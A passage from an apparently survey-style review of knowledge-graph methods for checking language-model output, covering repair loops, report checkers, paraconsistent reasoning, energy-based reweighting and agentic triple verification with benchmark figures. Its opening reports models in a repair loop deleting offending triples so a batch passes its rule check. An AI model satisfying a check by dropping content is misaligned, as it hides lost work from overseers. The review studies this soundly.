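The checked graphs did far worse. Kaiser and colleagues attribute this mainly to the benchmark, in which most questions need only one step through the graph. An unconstrained model can copy such facts almost word for word, while an ontology should help on questions that join several facts. This explains the very high scores on the right of the table, but not the loss of so many one-step facts on the left. The paper gives a better explanation for that loss, which is that HyDRA's ontology is designed without using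 the documents and so has no place for much of what they contain. The expected advantage on questions that join several facts has not been tested, apart from three illustrative queries.

When a batch broke many rules, the models sometimes dropped most or all of the offending triples instead of correcting them. The smaller batch passed because an absent triple conflicts with nothing. The same could happen with any assistant that has to revise an answer until no conflicts remain, so anyone who builds such a loop should measure how much true content remains afterward. The models also occasionally swapped subject and object. HyDRA now swaps them back automatically, without the loop, if the reversed triple breaks no rule.

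Recent systems still use this kind of loop. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes a graph about machine-learning models of the forces between atoms. SHACL shapes test each new part of the graph, and a language model repairs that part until no new issues appear. When the entry for a model called AlchemBERT lacked its training dataset, the repair model added it from the original sources. Because one repair can clear or create violations elsewhere, the system in *Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (2026) rechecks the whole graph after every change.

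A graph that satisfies all its rules may still contain nonsense. In an example from *A Formal Diagnostic Framework for Graph Repair Systems* (2025), a logic-based repair program clears a violation by giving someone the made-up value "new_1475" as a phone number.

### Checking reports against case files

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a checker built at the University of Bamberg for reports on damaged medical devices. The reports come from a sworn expert witness whose findings can carry legal weight, and confidentiality rules keep the case data on local machines. HAIMEDA compares the model's text with the case documents and uses no knowledge graph. It flags unsupported statements as well as conflicting ones, which makes it stricter than a pure contradiction check.

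A logical check runs before the model writes anything, to make sure that it has enough material. For a damage narrative, for example, the file must satisfy

$$(\text{type} \land \text{serial number} \land \text{category}) \lor (\text{category} \land \text{damage description} \land \text{party})$$

If the serial number is missing, the first combination fails, but the second may still hold. The system generates the text unless both fail.

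After the model has written its text, HAIMEDA extracts dates, numbers and identifiers from the source and the output and compares them by pattern matching. It accepts 03.11.2024 as equivalent to 2024-11-03, but flags BF-1HTJO where the source has BF-1HTJ0, with a zero at the end. Free text can't be matched this exactly, so the system combines five measures of similarity between each sentence and the source, and shows doubtful sentences to the expert for correction.

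Sigloch and Benzmüller ran each component 100 times on real statements, planted errors and texts with information removed:

| What the component checks | Invented content found | Missing content found |
|---|---|---|
| Input before writing | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Full statements | 72% | 65% |

The component caught only 83 percent of the planted serial-number errors, even though comparing two serial numbers is an exact operation. Sigloch and Benzmüller note that the results depend on how well the extraction patterns cover the domain. If the patterns miss a serial number, the system can't compare it with the graph. The tests also included correct statements, but the table doesn't report how many of them the checker wrongly flagged.

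In a small trial, the expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without. The system cut his total time by 30 percent. Writing took half as long, but someone has to deal with everything a checker flags, and the final review took twice as long.

### When the store contradicts itself

A contradiction check can fail completely if the graph is already inconsistent. Suppose an editor has accepted both of Russell's birthplaces and has also declared that the two cities differ. The graph now entails both that Mobile and Tampa are the same city and that they are not. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, a principle called explosion. For example, since the cities are the same, "the cities are the same or the Giants won in 2016" is true. Since the cities are also not the same, the Giants must have won in 2016. The graph stays inconsistent whatever claim is added, so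 the gate blocks every new claim.

With SHACL, a builder can avoid the problem by blocking only on new violations. For logical reasoning, another remedy is a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't prove unrelated statements. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, combine such a logic with a language model, which supplies verdicts on basic facts as a graph does in other systems.

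The model gets two separate prompts about each statement. One asks whether it can verify the statement, and the other asks whether it can refute it. When Allen and colleagues tried "America was discovered in 1492", the model could not verify it, because people had reached the Americas earlier, and could not refute it either, because the date is right from a European point of view. A single true-or-false question would have hidden that. The formal scheme has nine pairs of values, to allow for replies that follow neither format, but only four occurred in the tests. An extended version by Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), under the same title, gives their frequencies. These are for the three larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

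| Can verify | Can refute | Meaning | Share of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True, according to the model | 22.8% |
| No | Yes | False, according to the model | 35.7% |
| Yes | Yes | The model's answers conflict | 31.0% |
| No | No | The model has no verdict | 10.6% |

The same model both verified and refuted a statement in almost a third of cases. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, but the result is a good argument against relying on a judge's answer to one leading question.

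If the system abstains on the last two rows, its remaining verdicts are more accurate. On SimpleQA, the larger models had a macro F1 of 0.736, against 0.657 for a single true-or-false question. Macro F1 gives true and false statements equal weight. But the larger models gave a verdict on only 58 percent of the statements, while the single question covered all of them, so part of the gain must come from skipping hard cases. A fairer comparison would let the single-question judge skip its 42 percent least confident answers too, but the main comparison doesn't include this. The method also took more than twice as long.

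Allen and colleagues then used GPT-4o to check a small store of drug facts and rules, some of them deliberately wrong. According to one rule, benzodiazepines are not addictive. The reasoner derived 712 statements from the original 228, including that Valium is not addictive, and GPT-4o judged each derived statement. Its disagreements produced 92 conflicts, which covered all 25 opioids classed as non-addictive in the store. The reasoner marked the disputed statements and continued with the rest. An ordinary consistency check would not have found the false rule about benzodiazepines, because nothing in the store contradicted it. The result depended on the model being right about the drugs. Allen and colleagues call the example artificial, and the number of conflicts doesn't show how many wrong statements the model missed.

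The title's "sound and complete" refers to the reasoner. Sound means that everything the reasoner derives follows from its premises under every assignment of verdicts to basic facts that the logic allows. Complete means that the reasoner can derive everything that follows in this way. The proof shows that a language model's verdicts are one such assignment, so results already proved for the logic carry over. The proof requires the verdicts to stay fixed, so the system saves the model's first verdict on each statement and reuses it.

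The theorem doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are true. It would hold even for a model that answered at random, provided the system saved its answers, and a mistaken first verdict stays in place for the rest of the reasoning. The theorem also assumes that the wording in the prompt faithfully expresses the formal statement. Allen and colleagues state that their theorems don't concern the quality of the verdicts, but a reader who knows only the title could easily expect them to.

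## Treating the graph as evidence to be weighed

A soft check adjusts confidence in a claim by degrees and never rejects it outright, whereas strict gates and contradiction checks give only a yes or a no. The soft check raises confidence in the claim that the Giants won the World Series in 2014. It somewhat lowers confidence in the claim that they won in 2016, which has no supporting triple, and greatly lowers confidence in the claim that Lou Seal is the Dodgers' mascot, which conflicts with the graph.

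One argument for soft checks is that graphs are incomplete. A missing triple is reasonable evidence against a claim on a subject the graph covers well, but very weak evidence on an obscure one, and a yes-or-no rule treats both cases the same. The other argument is that a text and a graph can word the same relation differently. A text may say that someone "played for" a club where the graph has "member of sports team". A program that accepts only exact matches will reject true claims over wording, while one that accepts near matches has to measure how near they are, and might as well use that score instead of rounding it to pass or fail. The score still has to lead to a decision, so a soft check usually ends with a threshold or a human reader.

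### A formula for weighing

Li and Song give this idea an exact form. Suppose a model answers the quiz question about Lou Seal's team with two candidates, 2016 with probability 0.6 and 2014 with probability 0.4. The check gives each candidate an energy, a number that measures how poorly it fits the graph, and then adjusts the probabilities:

$$P_\lambda(\rho) = \frac{P_0(\rho)\,e^{-\lambda E(\rho)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\rho'} P_0(\rho')\,e^{-\lambda E(\rho')}$$

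Here $\rho$ is a candidate (strictly, a whole line of reasoning with its answer), and $P_0(\rho)$ is its prior, the probability the model gave it before the check. $E(\rho)$ is its energy, $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how strongly the graph counts, and $e$ is about 2.718. $Z$ is the sum of the adjusted weights of all candidates $\rho'$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Let the 2014 answer fit the graph perfectly, with energy 0, and give the 2016 answer energy 2 because no triple supports it. With $\lambda = 1$:

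| Answer | Prior | Energy | Prior × $e^{-\text{energy}}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.081 | 0.17 |
| 2014 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.83 |

The check has reversed the model's preference. With $\lambda = 0$, it would have left the priors unchanged. With $\lambda$ at about 0.2, the two answers would have been equally probable, and with $\lambda = 3$, the 2016 answer would have had a probability below 0.5%.

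The energy is a sum of penalties for names that match their nodes poorly, steps that fit a relation badly, and triples from doubtful sources. Reversing "mascot of", for example, adds a large penalty. If the graph has no path for a candidate, the raw energy is infinite, and Li and Song replace it with a finite cap, which they call slack. The 2 in the table is a cap of this kind. A builder can set the cap high where the graph is nearly complete and low where it isn't. Reliable evidence against a claim should add more energy than missing evidence does, so the claim about the Dodgers might get an energy of 6.

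Li and Song prove that the formula gives the only distribution $P$ that minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[E]$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the model's own, and the second is $\lambda$ times the average energy under the new probabilities. The formula therefore changes the model's probabilities as little as possible for the reduction in energy it achieves. This is a good reason to choose it over other ways of combining the two numbers, but it does not show that answers become more accurate. The paper is purely theoretical and does not claim that they do.

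A strict gate is the limiting case of an infinite penalty. Give the unsupported answer an energy of $M$ instead of 2, keep $\lambda$ at 1, and its new probability becomes

$$\frac{0.6\,e^{-M}}{0.6\,e^{-M} + 0.4}$$

At $M = 10$ this probability is about 0.007 percent. As $M$ goes to infinity, it falls to zero and the 2014 answer gets all the probability. With more candidates, the supported ones would share the probability in their original proportions, as if a strict gate had deleted the rest. With a finite penalty, an unsupported candidate stays on the list, and its probability can rise again if a later search finds a missing triple.

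No search can recover an answer to which the model gave zero probability. If the model proposes only 2016, the correct answer, 2014, has a prior of 0. Its final probability is therefore also 0, even though the graph contains it, because the formula multiplies by the prior. As the only candidate, 2016 ends up with probability 1 despite its energy of 2. A builder can avoid this by adding candidates from the graph before the weighing starts.

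The formula also depends only on differences in energy. If the 2014 triple is missing too, both answers get energy 2 and the probabilities return to 0.6 and 0.4. A high probability therefore doesn't show that the graph supports an answer. Li and Song suggest releasing an answer as graph-backed only when a separate support score reaches some threshold $\theta$, and otherwise abstaining or marking it as unverified. If the score is calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.8 are right 80 percent of the time, the error rate among released answers is at most $1-\theta$. Only a test against known answers can establish calibration. The 0.83 in the table came from energies chosen for the example, so it doesn't mean the answer has an 83 percent chance of being right.

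Raising $\lambda$ also gives more weight to errors in linking and in the graph. If these errors shift each energy by at most $\delta$, the probability of any answer moves by at most $\tanh(\lambda\delta)$. For $\delta = 0.5$, that limit is 0.46 when $\lambda$ is 1 and 0.91 when $\lambda$ is 3.

### Letting a language model weigh the triples

Working systems can do without the formula by showing the triples to a language model and leaving the weighing to it. Early systems of this kind, such as KAPING, looked up the things named in the question and added the triples to the prompt. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, used the graph to correct the model's draft answer instead, and as far as they knew they were the first to do so. Their system, Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting (KGR), is the five-stage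 pipeline whose robustness Lavrinovics and colleagues doubted. It is meant to catch errors that a lookup from the question can miss. When asked for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, ChatGPT replied that Nicolas Chopin was born on June 17, 1771. The question doesn't mention Nicolas by name, so a search for the names in it may never reach his entry. KGR searches for the names in the draft answer instead:

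1. The model splits its draft into claims, here that Chopin's father was Nicolas and that Nicolas was born on June 17, 1771.
2. It picks out the important entities, and the system fetches the triples around them from Wikidata.
3. It reads those triples in batches and selects the relevant ones, including a birth date of April 15, 1771.
4. It compares each claim with the selected triples and suggests a revision.
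5. It rewrites the draft.

Some answers need more than one round of the cycle. Asked which region has as its capital the city where Alex Shevelev died, ChatGPT answered that he died in Moscow, the capital of Russia's Central Federal District. The first round changed Moscow to Rome. The model had marked the claim about the district as correct, since Moscow is its capital, and did not change it. The draft therefore gave Rome as the capital of a Russian district, and the second round changed the district to Lazio. Correcting one claim can make the next one false, which is a good reason to recheck the whole text after any edit.

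In KGR, the model determines how each triple is used, so a triple that conflicts with the answer does not force a change. If Wikidata returns nothing useful, the answer depends on what the model learned in training.

Guan and colleagues tested KGR on three sets of questions, using 50 from each. These are the percentages of answers from ChatGPT that matched the reference exactly:

| Method | Simple Question | Mintaka (complex) | HotpotQA (multi-step) |
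|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 22.0 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| Reasoning step by step | 10.0 | 53.1 | 24.5 |
| Revising from web pages (CRITIC) | 12.0 | 51.0 | 30.6 |
| Triples looked up from the question | 54.0 | 48.0 | 28.0 |
| KGR | 58.0 | 53.1 | 32.7 |

The graph clearly helped on Simple Question, which consists of one-step questions built from a knowledge graph. The evidence that checking the draft works better than looking up the question is weaker. KGR, which checks the draft, led on Simple Question by two answers out of 50, or four points. With an older model, text-davinci-003, looking up the question did better. On Mintaka, step-by-step reasoning without a graph did just as well.

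The graph's advantage was clearer when checking was repeated. KGR's results on HotpotQA stayed steady, while CRITIC's tended to worsen because its web searches returned different evidence each time.

Most of KGR's failures began with the choice of entities and triples. The model sometimes picked out words as common as "films", which brought in a flood of useless triples. Pham, Nguyen and Bui (2025), in *ClaimPKG*, redesigned that part of the process. Their system judges a claim without rewriting it, and it begins by drawing a pseudo-subgraph, a sketch of the triples one would expect to find if the claim were true. For "Lou Seal's team won the World Series in 2014" the sketch would be:

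- Lou Seal → mascot of → unknown_0
- unknown_0 → won World Series of → 2014

A small model trained for the task generates the sketch. A prefix tree, like the one in graph-constrained reasoning, restricts the model to entity names that exist in the graph but lets it word the relations freely. The system then gathers the nodes connected to Lou Seal and those connected to 2014, and prefers a node that appears in both groups through relations similar to the ones in the sketch. The Giants node appears in both groups through such relations. Because the model may misinterpret a claim, it generates five sketches, and the system pools the triples they lead to. A larger general-purpose model takes these triples and gives a verdict with a short justification.

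The main test used 2,000 claims from FactKG, a benchmark of about 108,000 claims based on DBpedia. ClaimPKG judged 85.2 percent correctly with Qwen2.5-72B as the final judge and 84.6 percent with Llama-3.3-70B. Two earlier systems, GEAR and KG-GPT, reached 76.7 and 74.7 percent, even though they received the right entities in advance. Much of the lead comes from training, since accuracy fell to 77.6 percent when Pham and colleagues replaced the small trained model with a 70-billion-parameter model that was given only examples in its prompt.

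Removing the search for unknown nodes reduced accuracy far more, to 65.1 percent, which is lower than the same judge's accuracy with no graph. The judge's instructions probably contributed. They state that the triples are all the relevant knowledge that can be retrieved, and that the judge should treat a denial as true if the triples don't include the denied fact. This is the closed-world assumption. Under this rule, if the search misses the 2014 triple, the judge should accept "The Giants did not win in 2014". The rule suits FactKG, where every claim is either supported or refuted. In a general assistant it would turn failed searches into confirmed denials, so anyone who reuses a published checker should read its prompt first.

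### Scoring how far two graphs overlap

*KEA Explain* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) reaches its verdict by calculation. A language model first turns the text into a small graph of claims. The system links the entities to Wikidata and builds a second graph from Wikidata's triples and short descriptions of the entities, keeping the triple closest in meaning to each claim. It then groups labels that mean nearly the same thing, such as "Paris" and "capital of France", so that differences in wording don't count as differences of fact.

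The system compares the two graphs with a graph kernel, a function that scores how much structure they share. The kernel first counts the labels the graphs have in common. In each later round, it gives every node a new label that combines its old label with those of its neighbors, then counts again. Two nodes therefore continue to match only if their neighbors' labels also match.

In the paper's worked example, both graphs state that the capital of France is Paris, but one gives the currency as the euro and the other as the franc. Relations count as nodes here, so each graph has five labels. The graphs share four labels at the start (France, capital, Paris and currency), three after one round and two after the next. A graph compared with itself would score five each time, so the similarity is

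$$\frac{4+3+2}{5+5+5} = 0.6$$

The system flags a text as a hallucination if the similarity falls below a threshold, which Haskins and Adams set at 0.3 for the comparison with Wikidata. The text with the wrong currency would pass, although half of its facts are false. The full system runs five rounds instead of two, but the score, counted the same way, would still be at least a third. A single score for a whole graph can miss a false triple among true ones, whereas checking each triple would have found the wrong currency.

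Haskins and Adams tested the Wikidata version on 1,908 sentences from biographies that GPT-3 had written. Human annotators had found 73 percent of the sentences inaccurate.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (compares several answers from the model) | 0.843 | 0.917 | 0.879 |
| AlignScore (a trained text comparison) | 0.809 | 0.981 | 0.886 |
| KEA Explain | 0.734 | 0.984 | 0.841 |

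Precision here is the share of flagged sentences that were inaccurate, and recall is the share of inaccurate sentences that the method flagged. The F1 of 0.841 is slightly below the score for flagging every sentence, which is about 0.844. An appendix gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on inaccurate and accurate sentences, as 0.523, where chance is 0.5. These figures imply that KEA Explain cleared fewer than one accurate sentence in ten. Haskins and Adams blame the low precision on obscure people and things that the system couldn't find in Wikidata, and argue that missing a hallucination is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Even if so, a checker that flags almost every sentence doesn't help its user decide which ones to recheck.

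The same kernel did much better with a source that covered the subject. For summaries of news articles, the system built the second graph from the article itself, and balanced accuracy was 0.761 on a set of 1,600 summaries and 0.711 on a smaller set. The best competing method, GraphEval with a classifier called TrueTeacher, reached 0.792 and 0.781. Part of the contrast with the biographies comes from tuning, because Haskins and Adams chose the thresholds for summaries to maximize balanced accuracy and the threshold for biographies to maximize F1. They also tuned and tested each threshold on the same benchmark, and the best values ranged from 0.15 to 0.5, so a new user couldn't just copy one.

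### Labelling an answer without changing it

A soft check can also leave the reader to weigh the evidence. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) describes a verification layer built at the drug company Novo Nordisk for biomedical questions. It works on top of any system that retrieves documents and writes an answer from them, and it never alters the answer.

TripleCheck breaks the answer into triples in two ways, by prompting GPT-4.1 and by running an in-house program that recognizes genes, drugs, diseases and their relations. It merges the results and makes two separate comparisons. For the first, it extracts triples from the retrieved documents and looks for a match. If it finds none, a language model judges whether the text implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. For the second, it looks for the triple in a large biomedical graph, and failing that, it finds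 documents that mention both entities and has a language model judge those. The reader then sees one of four labels on each triple:

| Retrieved documents | Graph | What the label may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Support | Established and properly cited |
| No support | Support | Probably true, but the citation is missing |
| Support | No support | New finding, or a gap in the graph |
| No support | No support | Possible hallucination |

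Separate warnings mark any triple that the documents or the graph contradict.

The graph is most useful in the second row. González and colleagues ran TripleCheck on SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. The graph alone supported about a tenth of the claims that SciFact lists as unsupported or contradicted. One was that vitamin B12 deficiency raises levels of homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood. This is well known, but the abstract paired with the claim didn't say so. A gate that relied only on the retrieved text would have blocked this true statement, which just needed a better reference.

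On SciFact's development set, TripleCheck had an F1 of 0.70. Four existing text classifiers, also not trained on SciFact, scored between 0.40 and 0.79, and two of them beat TripleCheck. The score is weak evidence about the graph, because to compare TripleCheck with the benchmark's labels, González and colleagues counted a claim as supported only if the retrieved text backed every triple in it. The graph could change a verdict to "refuted" but not to "supported", so its correct result on the B12 claim would not have counted.

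### No guarantee, but evidence to read

The main objection to soft checks is that, unlike a strict gate, they cannot guarantee that every released claim follows from the graph. In KGR and ClaimPKG, a language model makes the final decision, and it can misjudge a claim even when given the right triples. Pham and colleagues examined 200 of ClaimPKG's wrong verdicts and traced 143 to faulty reasoning by the judge, 57 to missing evidence and none to the sketches. The judges date from 2024, and a newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it still could not guarantee correct verdicts.

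Replacing the judge with arithmetic doesn't restore the guarantee either. KEA Explain computes its verdict but can still accept a false currency. In Li and Song's formula, high enough model confidence outweighs the graph. If the priors in the worked case had been 0.9 for 2016 and 0.1 for 2014, with the same energies and $\lambda = 1$, the 2016 answer would have won at about 0.55. Any method that weighs the graph against something else must sometimes decide against the graph.

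Defenders reply that a user can still inspect the evidence, and ClaimPKG's errors partly support this. In the 143 cases where the reasoning was faulty but retrieval was not, a careful reader could in principle have noticed the mistake by comparing the triples with the verdict. In the other 57, the reader would have seen a fluent justification with no sign of what evidence was missing.

It is less clear how much the explanations help readers. KEA Explain looks for pairs of triples that agree in two parts and differ in the third, and a language model turns the differences into a paragraph. When a summary stated that the cricketer Ben Stokes had broken his neck, the explanation correctly pointed out that he had broken his wrist after punching a locker, but it also included a vague objection about a cricket ground. Haskins and Adams rated 20 explanations on a five-point scale, and the average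 fell from 4.85 for the most inaccurate summaries to 3.15 for the least inaccurate. The explanations were therefore weakest on subtle errors, which readers are least likely to catch unaided.

González and colleagues asked one biomedical researcher to review 30 claims with TripleCheck's evidence. The researcher liked being able to accept some parts of an answer and question others, but warned that too much detail could overwhelm people. When only the graph supported a claim, the researcher attributed the missing citation to poor retrieval and trusted the claim, treating the graph as the more objective source. That trust may be misplaced, since software extracted the graph's relations from papers, patents and trial records. González and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in a system even when it was wrong. They plan to measure how accurately and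 how quickly people judge answers with and without TripleCheck.

Until there are results of that kind, the reply is convincing mainly for people who would check the sources anyway, such as someone drafting a drug approval document where every statement needs a reference. The reply fails when software acts on the verdict and nobody reads the triples. Anyone building such a system needs either measured error rates for the whole system or a strict gate for claims that could do serious harm.

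## Treating the graph as one fallible source among several

Under the fourth view, the graph has no special authority, and people look for more evidence before settling a conflict. For example, if the graph has no record of the Giants winning the 2016 World Series, someone can look in a newspaper archive. The same archive would expose the mistake if an editor had entered the Giants as the winner by error.

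Text covers far more than any graph, and the people and programs that fill graphs make mistakes. Some checkers judge a triple by how well it fits the rest of the same graph. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* that such methods can't measure the accuracy of the graph itself. Few people would object in principle to treating the graph as one fallible source among several, but it is harder to say whether current systems can find its errors without adding their own.

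### The graph first, then the web

Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models*, built a checker that searches the web only when the graph doesn't settle a claim. It works in four steps:

1. The system links the names in the claim to nodes and fetches every DBpedia triple that contains one of them. This is a one-hop lookup, so it doesn't follow chains of triples.
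2. A small ranking model scores the triples for relevance, and the system keeps the best five.
3. A language model labels the claim supported, refuted or "not enough information". Either of the first two labels ends the check.
4. If the label is "not enough information", the model rewrites the claim as three to five search queries. The system collects up to 100 web snippets, keeps the best five and classifies the claim again.

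The triples were not enough to decide the claim "Eric Trump's father is banned from ever becoming president". The web search found a news article that called Donald Trump the president-elect, and the system refuted the claim. About 23 percent of all test cases needed a web search.

The main test used 1,000 claims from FEVER, a benchmark that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences. Kolli and colleagues first removed every claim that FEVER labels "not enough information". GPT-4o mini did the classifying in all rows except the last:

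| Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| DBpedia only | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Web only | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| DBpedia, then web | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| DBpedia, then web, with GPT-4.1 mini | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.931 |

DBpedia gave precise verdicts but missed many claims. Adding it to the web search raised F1 by less than one point when the same language model read both sources, a difference too small to mean much on 1,000 claims. The gain was about three points when a smaller classifier, DeBERTa, read the web snippets, but the language model still read the triples, so part of that gain may come from the stronger model rather than the graph. The graph's main benefit was that roughly three-quarters of the claims needed no web search.

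On FactKG, the hybrid had an F1 of 0.77 and ClaimPKG had an accuracy of 85 percent. The samples and measures differ, but ClaimPKG can also search for unnamed nodes, which a one-hop lookup can't do.

The headline F1 of 0.93 also leaves out the hardest cases, the claims labelled "not enough information". When Kolli and colleagues included them, accuracy was 70 percent. One cause is the prompt for the web stage, which lets the language model answer only "supported" or "refuted", so a claim that no source covers still gets one of those verdicts. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't handle such claims properly. This is a serious fault in a gate, because the claims a model invents are often ones that no source covers.

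They defend the exclusion by questioning FEVER's labels. They sampled 150 claims that FEVER labels "not enough information" but for which their system had found evidence, and asked two people and a language model whether the evidence was sufficient. At least one of the two people accepted it in over 70 percent of cases, which is a lenient standard. Agreement between the two was only 0.385 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also left out claims for which the system had found nothing. The exercise shows that many of FEVER's labels are open to dispute, since a web search can turn up facts that Wikipedia lacks, but it doesn't justify a checker that never reports having too little evidence.

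Another problem is that the system checks DBpedia first. If a false claim matches a wrong triple there, the system accepts the claim without searching the web. To catch that error, someone has to check DBpedia's triples.

### Checking the triples against documents

*Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (Adam and Kliegr, 2024) describes an early attempt to find sources for Wikidata statements. The program first queries Wikidata for statements that lack a required reference. For Václav Havel, the former Czech president, it found 53. It then searches Google for the words of each statement, excluding Wikipedia, and opens the top five results. It gives these to a language model one paragraph at a time and asks whether the paragraph proves the statement, hints at it or does neither. The program accepts only proof as confirmation. It took about 15 seconds to confirm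 that Havel had received the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize, and it saved the supporting paragraphs.

Adam and Kliegr tried only a handful of Wikidata statements. For a larger test, they took 1,719 true biomedical statements, each with a research abstract that supports it, and made the same number of false ones. Of the statements the model confirmed, 88 percent were true, but it confirmed only 44 percent of the true ones, even when given the right abstract. A program of this kind can therefore add references to a graph, but its failure to confirm a triple is only weak evidence that the triple is wrong.

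More recent systems search repeatedly. Ma, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification*, present SHARP, an agent in which a language model chooses each next step. SHARP retrieves the three most similar cases from a bank of 200 worked examples and writes a plan. It then has up to ten turns, in which it can use five tools:

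- look up the definition of an entity or relation
- list an entity's neighbors in the graph
- find paths of up to three steps between two entities
- search Wikipedia
- search the web

It can revise the plan after each result, and it ends with a verdict of true or false and the evidence it collected. When asked whether Kemp's thicket rat belongs to *Gliricidia*, it found that the rat is a mammal and *Gliricidia* is a genus of plants. It found nothing in the graph or the text to connect them, and rejected the triple.

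The SHARP agent judged 87.1 percent of triples correctly on a test set from Freebase and 93.6 percent on one from Wikidata. Ma and colleagues had made half the triples in each set false by swapping in another entity of the same type. Removing the Wikipedia and web tools lowered accuracy by 11 points on the Freebase set and 13 on the Wikidata set, and removing the graph tools lowered it by 9 and 10 points. This is good evidence for combining text with the graph.

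The evidence that SHARP records is less reliable than its verdicts. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 100 correct verdicts, the recorded evidence was enough to justify 85. Each check cost about one cent on the Freebase set and 0.6 cents on the Wikidata set. Wikidata has about 1.5 billion statements, so checking them all once would cost roughly 9 to 17 million dollars. Ma and colleagues recommend using SHARP for selective audits under human supervision. When the evidence is thin or conflicting, they want the system to abstain and pass the triple to a curator rather than change the graph automatically.

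### AgentKGV and a company's real errors

*AgentKGV* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from Sungkyunkwan University and the Korean internet company NAVER, focuses heavily on cost. It trains a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to search well. The model first decides whether it can judge the triple from memory. If not, it writes a query from parts of the triple, reads the top five documents and either gives a verdict or tries different wording. For "Hamlet, written by, Shakespeare" it might try "Hamlet author", because documents rarely use the graph's phrasing. A summary of earlier searches helps it avoid repeating them, and it has at most eight turns.

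Training has two stages. In the first, the small model learns from a larger model's successful cases, copying the last query and the verdict that followed it. In the second, it practices on whole cases and earns a reward of

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} - \alpha \cdot \max(0, N - 1)$$

where $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −0.5 for an unreadable one. $N$ is the number of searches, and $\alpha$ is a small penalty for each search after the first. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a correct verdict after three searches earns 0.9. The model therefore learns to stop once more searching is unlikely to change the verdict.

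AgentKGV reached a macro F1 of 0.871 on triples with rare relations from T-REx, a set of Wikidata triples matched to text, compared with 0.777 for a single search. The second training stage cut the average number of searches from 3.24 to 1.63 without lowering accuracy. The false triples in this test were again artificial.

Heo and colleagues also tried AgentKGV on a Korean company's graph, where the errors came from a program that extracted triples from documents. Human annotators had marked 337 triples true and 114 false. AgentKGV's F1 score was 0.794 on the true triples and 0.422 on the false ones, for a macro F1 of 0.608. Labeling every triple false would give an F1 of 0.40 on the false ones.

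The two class scores imply that AgentKGV flagged about 123 triples as false, of which about 50 were false and 73 were true. It missed another 64 errors. It classified about 70 percent of all the triples correctly, whereas calling every triple true would have scored 75 percent. The flags still have some use to an editor, since 123 triples chosen at random would be expected to contain only 31 errors. But deleting every flagged triple would do more harm than good, because most of them are true. The test differs from T-REx in language, subject matter and search engine as well as in the kind of error, so it can't show which of these caused the drop. Heo and colleagues call the test a sanity check because it is so small.

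### The FactCheck benchmark

Shami and colleagues test more broadly with FactCheck, a benchmark of 13,530 triples from three sources. The first, FactBench, mixes true triples from DBpedia and Freebase with false ones made by altering true ones. The other two are samples from the graphs YAGO and DBpedia, in which people judged each triple. The DBpedia sample has 1,092 relations, compared with 10 in FactBench and 16 in the YAGO sample.

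Shami and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) and GPT-4o mini. They first asked each model to judge the triples from memory, with a plain question or with more structured prompts, and then gave it documents found by web search. For the search, a language model turned each triple into a sentence and wrote up to ten questions about it. A program sent the sentence and the three best questions to Google, dropped pages from the graph's own source, and passed on extracts from the ten most relevant documents. Finally, the four open models voted, and a larger model or GPT-4o mini broke any ties.

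The table gives F1 for true triples and then for false ones. Ranges cover the five models, except in the last column, where they cover the different tie-breakers.

| Triples from | Share true | Memory, plain question | Retrieved text | Vote after retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 54% | 0.52–0.75 / 0.71–0.74 | 0.83–0.91 / 0.80–0.90 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| YAGO | 99% | 0.42–0.82 / 0.01–0.02 | 0.89–0.96 / 0.02–0.03 | 0.93–0.94 / 0.02 |
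| DBpedia | 85% | 0.56–0.85 / 0.29–0.36 | 0.74–0.82 / 0.33–0.39 | 0.80–0.81 / 0.39 |

Retrieval helped a lot on FactBench. On DBpedia it only slightly improved the detection of false triples, and for some models it lowered the score on true ones. Shami and colleagues suggest that DBpedia's many relations make it harder to retrieve relevant text. YAGO's sample has only about 14 false triples, so calling every triple false would score just 0.02 on them, and no method did noticeably better. Doing the same on DBpedia would score 0.26, and the best result there was about 0.40.

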